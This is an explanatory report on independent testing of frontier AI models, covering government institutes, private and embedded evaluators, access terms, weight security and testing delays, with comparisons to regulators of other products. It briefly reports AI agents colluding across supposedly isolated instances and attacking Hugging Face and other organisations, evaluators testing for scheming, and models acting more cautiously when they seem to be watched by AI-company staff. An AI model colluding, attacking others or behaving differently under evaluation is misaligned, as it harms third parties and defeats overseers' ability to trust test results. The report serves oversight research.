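The problem seemed to spread later that month. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies", and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.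 Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

The dispute had eased by October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, but he did not list them all. He acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

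AISI has to keep developers willing to cooperate, which could tempt it to soften a report. NIOSH does not have this problem, because mask makers need its approval. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a report. It published its unflattering results for Astra four days after Politico's report, when its access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt. This is only one case, but a tester anxious to please developers would have withheld those results.

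The access dispute affected which models AISI could examine. If AISI cannot get a model before release, it has no early results to soften, and the developer loses the chance to fix any problems its tests would have found. A rule that the United States tests first would be less damaging than a refusal, provided AISI still had enough time to test afterwards. AISI could then also check the American results, but only if the American authorities shared them.

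### CAISI's independence

CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. It therefore has to look for faults in a company's model while keeping that company willing to talk to it. This conflict is milder than the one at the Minerals Management Service, because CAISI collects no revenue from AI. But its purposes include tracking how the United States compares with other countries in AI, and it also tests foreign models. Officials who would welcome a harsh report on a Chinese model could be unhappy with one on an American model.

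CAISI has come under political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took the details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre.

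The Associated Press also reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

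Nobody has shown that CAISI's role as industry's contact, or its ties to the White House, changed a published result. This is weak reassurance, because CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June and outsiders have had few results to check for interference. Even honest reports would do little for the public if the government kept them all to itself, as the British government did with its cladding tests after 2001.

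OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, as mask manufacturers did for NIOSH. This poses a similar risk to both agencies' independence, but the pressure on CAISI could be greater. NIOSH deals with many manufacturers and has legal backing, while CAISI depends on a handful of developers for both models to test and political support. A fixed budget and a statutory duty to publish would make CAISI less dependent on them and on the White House.

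### What the EU has done since August 2026

Before it gained its new powers, the European Commission was in a weaker position than AISI. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, but its spokesman could not say whether Anthropic would grant access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

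Since 2 August, the Commission has had powers over AI developers that AISI and CAISI have no equivalent of. It can demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a large-scale risk, Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's computer interface, or even to the source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

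Within a month, the Commission had used its power to demand information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests from late August. One concerned the security of models, their evaluation by outsiders, and how developers monitor them after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not themselves open one.

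On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations during tests. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but told journalists that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

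If she is right, a developer can answer written questions honestly and still leave out an incident that it never noticed. TÜV Rheinland's reliance on PIP's paperwork had a similar weakness. The threat of a fine may make developers answer more carefully, but they still could not report incidents they did not know about.

The Commission is therefore building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and is discussing this with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has a stronger legal right to demand a model than either AISI or CAISI has, but still lacks the people and equipment it needs to use that right. The AI Act also covers only models that developers put on the European market, so a company could keep a new model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and the Commission would have no right to demand it.

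## Private organisations that test AI models

Private evaluators have no legal power to demand access to a model, so they can test only what a developer agrees to show them. AISI has the same problem, but it has government backing. Some private evaluators charge developers for their work. Others refuse payment but still need the developer's permission for access.

### Who the evaluators are

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much work AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for scheming. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes scheming as a model covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave and builds tools for examining them.

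| Evaluator | Money | Developers it has worked with | Does it take payment from developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, including about $17 million through the philanthropic Audacious Project in 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Not for evaluations, but it accepts free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Began with philanthropic grants, now also offers a monitoring tool | Anthropic, OpenAI | Unclear |
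| Irregular | $80 million from investors, announced in 2025, and sales | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| Transluce | Mainly donations | OpenAI | Unclear |

Newer entrants include SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. UL Solutions, which certifies products such as electric drills, has begun certifying products with built-in AI. It is not yet a major tester of frontier models, though one of its employees helped write Brundage and colleagues' report on auditing.

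None of these organisations is known to hold an accreditation that covers frontier-model evaluation. UL's experience with drills would not qualify it to judge a model's hacking skill. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, said standards for accrediting evaluators were at an early stage. In September 2026 Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit.

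Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private organisations to do most of the auditing, with governments setting the rules and punishing negligence. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that sharing the work prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI. Several co-authors work for evaluators that would gain business from this plan. CAISI's small budget still suggests that the hiring problem is real, but that is also a reason to give CAISI more money.

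### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum lists three reasons for a developer to bring in an outside evaluator. The first is confirmation, or checking the developer's own work. An evaluator might rerun the tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or check whether the results support the developer's conclusion. If a model scores just below a threshold for a dangerous skill, for example, rerunning the tests for that skill is a good use of the evaluator's time.

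To test robustness, an evaluator uses its own methods to check whether the developer's conclusion holds up. Examples include Apollo's tests for scheming and attempts to break through a model's safeguards. Unlike rerunning the developer's tests, this can reveal a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff. A biologist might help write test questions about viruses, or a security company might supply a practice network for hacking tests, as Irregular did for the Anthropic tests in which models reached the real internet. This can make the developer's testing much better, but it doesn't make it independent, just as a toy maker's testing doesn't become independent when it hires a consultant to improve its factory laboratory.

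System cards can blur this difference by mentioning "external testing" without explaining what the outsiders did. Brundage and colleagues found that some did not name the evaluators. Their survey of the field at the end of 2025 found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and few had examined a model's internal workings. Evaluators mostly tested models and paid much less attention to how companies made safety decisions. They usually tested once, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting them back.

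### From contract to publication: METR at Anthropic

An engagement can go much further, as METR's did in 2026 when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix a new model's dangers.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Eleven weeks is a long time in this field, where some evaluators have had less than a week with a new model.

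METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, a week after the work ended. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether a finding depended heavily on it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, measured on well-specified tasks. Its main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, but stressed that it was very unsure.

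Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which kinds are missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

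His second reason is serious because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied to which passage. A toy-testing laboratory's report gives the method and the result, so another laboratory can repeat the measurement, whereas repeating METR's work would require another evaluator with the same access.

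### Six days at OpenAI

METR had much less time to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had only two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. To read all the messages and files in their six days, the three researchers would each have had to read almost 4,000 a day. They instead gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details, were wrong or sounded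 too confident.

This makes the report weak evidence that nothing else went wrong. It is better evidence for what the researchers did find, because they could go back and read the messages behind an important claim. OpenAI had also let outsiders see embarrassing records, which Volkswagen did not do until regulators left it little choice. But a company that controls the length of a visit can limit what the visitors find without editing their report.

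### Independence without a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still worry, like AISI, about losing access to their models. That worry could lead it to soften its results, even though it seems to lack a private laboratory's main reason for doing so, which is to protect revenue. METR can't do its most important work without unreleased models and internal records, which only a few companies have. Donors may also lose interest in an evaluator if no developer will give it access.

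METR's record in 2026 is fairly reassuring. In November, alongside its main report, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. OpenAI agreed to further work with METR even after the critical report in August.

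In the year of these cases, both companies were under heavy public pressure to let outsiders test their models, and dropping METR would have looked bad. That pressure may not last. Outsiders also cannot know how many evaluators the companies chose not to invite.

METR also tries to protect itself through its terms. In October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If every evaluator insisted on these terms, a developer could not avoid them by switching evaluators. But no regulator requires them, so a developer can still find an evaluator that asks for less.

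### Scale AI and the US institute

Ownership can also change after a government has chosen a tester. Scale AI sells training data and testing to AI developers. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to develop tests together. Developers could then have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that this would spare the government the cost of building its own testing facilities.

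The arrangement had two weaknesses from the start. Scale would be testing the models of companies that also bought other services from it. Developers also decided whether the institute saw their results, so they could withhold bad ones.

In June 2025, four months after the announcement, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for a stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. This gave Meta's competitors a reason not to show Scale their unreleased models, and Google and OpenAI were soon reported to be ending or reducing their business with the company.

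Scale and the institute kept working together after Meta's purchase, and in October 2026 they jointly announced the DualChem test. Scale may well have written good chemistry questions, but a rule on independence that applies only when the contract is signed would not have covered the purchase. The contract should require the evaluator to report any change of ownership and let the government end the arrangement if a developer buys a large stake.

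A similar question applies to Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in 2025. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months but is employed by another organisation. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give such evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

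The companies then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. On 22 September OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes more sense for a security hole that criminals could use than for a finding about the company's own conduct, which nobody outside could exploit. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic had become more flexible.

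Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's terms for METR differ considerably from OpenAI's terms for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR employees | Six Apollo employees, for four months |
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
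| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture | Information whose release would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

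Both evaluators can tell the public about redactions and how these affect their conclusions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report about chemical and biological weapons, has stricter terms than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review.

OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can do with information from conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps unverified remarks out of the reports, but it also means that Apollo needs OpenAI's approval to publish some of the evidence against the company.

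If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Staff at a firewalled toy laboratory can report to the regulator in confidence, but an OpenAI engineer reporting a problem to Apollo would have to let the company know first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

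The other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would cover less than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for "cool off periods", resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

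Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. He seems to be right, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access.

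Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and go for drinks with a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are useless to someone who doesn't know where to look. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But those inspectors work for the state, and the banks can't choose to end their access.

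Working inside a company could also affect an evaluator's results. Transluce found in August that models behaved somewhat differently depending on who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to respond more cautiously to apparent employees of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who tests a model from a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public would. It would be sensible to repeat some tests from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

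### How to protect secrets and weights

Developers have good reason to limit access, because an evaluator with poor security could let someone steal a model's weights and run the model without its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of security risk. The safeguards in this table are examples from ordinary security practice.

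| Risk | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights | Keep the weights on the developer's computers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains a copy on the model's answers | Limit and record the number of questions |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model during the test | Let evaluators change only a separate copy |
| Safety bypass | A method for defeating the safeguards leaks | Report it privately and fix it before publication |
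| Accidental exposure | An evaluator leaves results on an open server | Store sensitive results only in the secure workspace |
| Stolen credentials | A criminal gets an evaluator's password | Require a physical security key as well |
| Lingering access | An account still works after the project ends | Make every account expire automatically |

An evaluator can study a model's internals without holding the weights. It could write a program that suppresses the signals linked to recognising a test, run it on the developer's computers, and take away only a record of how the model's behaviour changed. Limits on outgoing data also make the weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, so copying it out of a workspace that can send only a gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days.

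This arrangement protects the developer, but the evaluator then has to trust the developer's computers. The developer could supply a safer version of the model for testing than the one it releases. To check for this, the evaluator could compare cryptographic hashes calculated during the test and from the released model. A hash is a short code calculated from the weights that will almost certainly change if even one of them does. Someone other than the developer would have to watch both calculations, because otherwise the developer could supply the same code twice.

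Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an evaluator's conclusion may depend on them. METR did not need to remove Anthropic's weights to learn what was speeding up the company's research, and limiting outgoing data would not have made that information safe to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. A regulator could then ask a second evaluator to check the redacted evidence, as the colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings.

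## What testing delays cost

Having a second evaluator check the redacted evidence would take more time. Each extra check, whoever does it, may stop a dangerous product but will probably delay some safe ones.

### Two errors and who bears them

A tester can make two kinds of error. It can approve a dangerous product, such as a toy car with too much lead, or it can hold back a safe one, for instance by taking so long to test a lead-free toy car that the maker misses the Christmas season.

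The first error mostly harms users and bystanders. The manufacturer suffers only if someone traces the injury back to the product. The second error reduces the manufacturer's sales, but whether it hurts anyone else depends on the product. Children can play with a different toy for a few months, but a patient who needs a better heart valve may die waiting for it, and a firefighter may have to keep using worse breathing apparatus.

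Injuries from an approved product are also easier to see than harm from a delay. If a heart valve breaks, the patient's family knows which product failed and whom to sue, but a death while a better valve is waiting for approval looks like any other death from heart disease. A government tester is therefore likely to get more blame for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one, which gives it a reason to be slow. A private laboratory hears mostly from manufacturers, who complain about delays and failed tests, so it has a reason to be quick and lenient.

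More testing time can reduce the first error, because the laboratory can take more samples or try more methods. A day in the queue before the test delays the product as much as a day of testing, but the laboratory learns nothing about the product from it.

### Why queues grow so quickly

The simplest formula for a queue is

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of products a test centre can handle in a month, and arrivals is the average number that manufacturers send in a month. The time includes both the wait and the test.

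| Capacity per month | Arrivals per month | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | A quarter of a month |
| 20 | 19 | 1 month |
| 20 | 19.8 | 5 months |
| 22 | 19.8 | Just under half a month |

A test centre that can handle 20 products a month spends about a day and a half on each. If an average of 19.8 products arrive each month, the average product waits almost five months before testing starts. Raising capacity by 10 percent, to 22 products a month, cuts the total time for waiting and testing by about 90 percent.

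Queues get this long because a test centre that receives nothing for a week can't use that week's capacity later. If ten extra products then arrive together, the centre can work through them only with its spare capacity, which is 0.2 products a month in the third row. Clearing them would take about 50 months.

The formula assumes that products arrive at random, that a single team tests them one at a time in order of arrival, that test lengths vary widely, and that no manufacturer leaves the queue. If every test took the same time, the five-month wait would fall to about two and a half months. The formula also gives a long-run average, which a centre this close to full capacity would take decades to settle at. If arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing. Real waiting times will differ from those in the table, but more realistic models also show a sharp rise near full capacity.

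A centre with little spare capacity also recovers slowly from a shutdown. Suppose the centre with 19 arrivals a month closes for six weeks, as NIOSH's respirator programme did in 2025. About 28 products pile up, and because the centre can test only one more product a month than it receives, it needs more than two years to clear them. With 16 arrivals a month, it would need six months. A government that staffs its test centre so tightly that nobody is ever idle saves on salaries, but manufacturers and users wait longer for products to be tested.

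### Private laboratories and the second queue

Private laboratories can add capacity without waiting for a legislature to approve more money. If manufacturers are waiting months for a test, a company can open a laboratory and charge them for faster testing. A state test centre facing the same queue may be unable to hire anyone until the next budget.

But if a government office must still review every laboratory report, new laboratories only move the queue from testing to review. Suppose laboratories send 15 reports a month to an office that can review 20. By the formula, each report spends a fifth of a month there. If new laboratories raise the number of reports to 19.8 a month, manufacturers get their tests sooner, but each report spends five months at the office.

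This is roughly what happened to cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and then a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews their reports. NIST's *Modules in Process List* explains that after the laboratory pays a fee, the programme assigns a report for review "as resources become available".

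*Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a company that helps manufacturers get cryptographic modules validated, gives monthly waiting times for government review from October 2023 to May 2024. The wait was about 400 days for modules submitted under the older of two standards. Under the newer standard, it rose from 647 days to 728 over the period. More laboratories could not have shortened these waits, because the laboratories had already finished their work.

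The programme greatly reduced the queue by doing less work on each module. From June 2024, it issued interim certificates after a lighter review. According to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, these certificates gave less assurance and lasted two years instead of five. Manufacturers who hold them have to come back sooner, so some of the work saved in 2024 was only postponed. The programme planned to return to normal certificates in 2025.

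The current length of the queue is unclear. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an undated ABI Research analysis, puts the wait for a review to begin at close to two years and the cost of certification at $200,000 or more. Archer (2026), writing for a vendor in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, says the programme had spent the past year working to reduce its backlog. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on automating validation, according to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Plans to Automate Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Rivers, 2026). Automation could increase the capacity of the review stage, which is the bottleneck.

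A slow review can leave computers less secure. An agency that is allowed to buy only validated modules may have to keep using an old one while a better one awaits validation. Some modules now in the queue use encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break today's methods.

### Medical devices and the 30-day limit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses private reviewers too, but it has a deadline for its own part of the work. Most medical devices that need its clearance go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A 1997 law lets manufacturers of eligible devices take their application to an accredited private organisation, which reviews it and sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

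The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers October 2022 to March 2026. The American government's fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
| Average days at the private reviewer before the FDA received the file | 102 | 96 | 74 | 83 |
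| Average days of FDA review | 31 | 29 | 41 | 17 |
| Average days from start to finish, including holds | 158 | 149 | 141 | 106 |

The 2026 averages understate the delays because they cover only finished cases. They leave out 15 of the 43 applications, which were still waiting for a decision and would tend to include the slowest cases.

Here the private review takes longer than the government's, partly because it includes the time manufacturers spend correcting their applications. The FDA handles fewer than 80 of these applications a year, so its speed is weak evidence that it could keep to 30 days if thousands of manufacturers used private reviewers.

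The report also contains some evidence on what the second review achieves. The private reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 finished cases. The FDA cleared 203 of these devices and found that nine were not substantially equivalent. Manufacturers withdrew most of the other 21. If the FDA had accepted every recommendation without its own review, it would have cleared at least those nine, or about one in 24 of the devices on which it reached a decision. Some of the nine may have been safe devices with poor paperwork. The reviewers may have recommended clearance every time because they were too lenient, but manufacturers could also have fixed or dropped weak applications before they reached the FDA.

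### How the FCC handed over approvals

The FCC used to approve radio devices itself, and it removed most of its queue by letting private certifiers approve them too. It designated 13 certifiers in June 2000, and manufacturers could then choose between a certifier and the FCC. *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure* (2000) reports that the FCC expected quicker approvals and hoped to move staff to enforcement.

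By the time the FCC decided in December 2014 to stop issuing certifications, private certifiers were handling more than 98 percent of them, according to CommLawBlog's *FCC Updates Equipment Certification Rules* (2015). Manufacturers' preference for private certifiers suggests that they were faster or easier to deal with, but manufacturers would also have chosen them if they were more lenient. ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs, opposed the complete handover and shared broadcasters' concerns about the quality of the certifiers' work.

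A faulty radio usually causes interference, which is less serious than the harm a faulty heart valve can do, and the FCC can act against a device after it goes on sale. The FCC also kept a role in approving some kinds of device, which certifiers can't approve without its guidance. In May 2026, it adopted its planned fast track for these devices if they are tested in American or partner-country laboratories (FCC 2026). Faster review rewards manufacturers for choosing those laboratories, but only while the ordinary review is slow enough that they want to avoid it.

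### OSHA and the wait to become a laboratory

Private laboratories add testing capacity only after the government recognises them. OSHA, which recognises the laboratories that certify workplace equipment such as electric drills, was slow to do this. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found in *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012) that the 13 applications OSHA approved in the five years to June 2012 had each taken between 1.2 and 5 years. Another 29 applications were still pending, 12 of them for between five and ten years, although recognition lasts only five.

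OSHA staff spent the equivalent of about two and a half months working on a new laboratory's application. Applicants' corrections took another 6 to 11 months in the three cases GAO examined. But the two new laboratories that OSHA approved had waited 2.6 and 5 years, so their applications must have spent much of that time waiting for someone to work on them. Four employees handled all the applications while also auditing about 120 sites around the world and answering questions from other agencies. One applicant asked about progress after several months and learned that nobody had opened the application.

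The official queue also understated demand. At least two of the eight laboratories GAO interviewed were holding back applications until OSHA had processed their earlier ones. One laboratory had hired specialists for new work and lost them during the wait.

Most of the longest-pending applications were renewals, and a laboratory that applied for renewal in time could keep testing. The delay therefore mainly hurt new laboratories and those that wanted to test more kinds of equipment, which left manufacturers with fewer laboratories to choose from.

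OSHA later told GAO that it had cut the average processing time from more than 48 months to less than 12, partly by communicating more clearly with applicants. But JET, a Japanese laboratory that applied in August 2018 to certify equipment under a single standard, waited much longer. According to OSHA's *Japan Electrical Safety & Environment Technology Laboratories* (2025), the agency visited JET's sites in May 2024 and published a favourable preliminary finding in April 2025. PolicyRisk's *Japan’s JET Lab Joins OSHA’s Official Safety-Testing Club* (2025) dates the recognition to 24 July 2025, almost seven years after the application. The pandemic probably caused some of this delay, and JET may have caused some itself. A programme to accredit AI evaluators would need enough staff to avoid such waits, since an evaluator that applied in 2018 would have prepared to test models that predate GPT-3.

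### Do faster approvals mean more recalls?

Medical devices allow a rough comparison of fast and slow approval, because private notified bodies assess them in Europe while the FDA decides whether to approve them in the United States. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found that new heart devices reached the European market three to seven years earlier than the American one. Only seven of the 27 devices they examined also had American approval.

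Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that had been approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the main results:

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
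|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with an alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

*Devices approved 1st in the EU linked to more safety issues*, from Becker's Spine, reports that researchers estimated the rate of alerts and recalls to be 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU as for those approved first in the US, after adjusting for other differences. The exact ratio is uncertain because only 11 devices in the US-first group had an alert or recall.

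The private notified bodies and the FDA were applying different rules, so this study doesn't show that the private bodies are worse testers, though supporters of government testing could use it to argue that. 24x7's *Study* explains that a device could go on sale in the EU if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical testing. For its strictest process, the FDA also wanted evidence that the device was effective for patients. A private laboratory might have stopped the bad devices if it had applied the American rules, and a government one might have approved them under the European rules.

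Differences in the delays also suggest that the rules are a cause. For devices approved in both places, the median gap was one month when the US used the 510(k) process and 36 months when it required a new application under its strictest process, although the FDA was responsible for both. Some of the longer gap could be due to manufacturers applying later in the US, but the FDA's demand for more evidence is a likely reason they applied later.

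The comparison has other limits. Of the 309 devices, 103 had no American approval, so the European group includes devices that the FDA might have rejected and others that their makers never submitted to it. The sample also leaves out devices approved only in the US. And recalls reflect only the faults that someone has found. The fraud with PIP's breast implants, for example, went undetected for years.

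Early approval may also have helped European patients less than the gap suggests. Research by Matthew Grennan and others, as Hwang described it to TCTMD, found that European doctors hardly used new devices until trial results came out. If so, doctors were waiting for much of the evidence that the FDA required. But waiting for results protects patients only if manufacturers publish their trials. Of the 75 devices that Hwang and colleagues classed as major innovations, only 49 percent had published results from their main trials.

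### Seven weeks in the lead

A medical device can stay on the market for many years, so a three-month delay takes up a small part of its life. AI models go out of date much faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a capability index. From February 2024 to June 2026, models that took the lead on this index held it for a median of about seven weeks. A two-month test could therefore take longer than a model's time in the lead.

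A testing delay puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors do not have to wait. If every developer has to wait two months, customers get each improvement two months later, but models come out in the same order and each leads for as long as before. Developers therefore have a reason to skip or shorten a voluntary test, and requiring the test for everyone removes most of that reason. Developers in countries without the rule would still gain an advantage.

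Developers rarely disclose how many days they give evaluators. The known periods from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, and some were for work other than testing a new model.

| Evaluator and task | Year | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and AISI, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | 2025 | Less than a week |
| US government, testing a covered model under Executive Order 14409 | 2026 | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
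| METR and another researcher, investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 2026 | Six days |
| METR, studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up | 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Apollo Research, embedded at OpenAI | From November 2026 | Four months |

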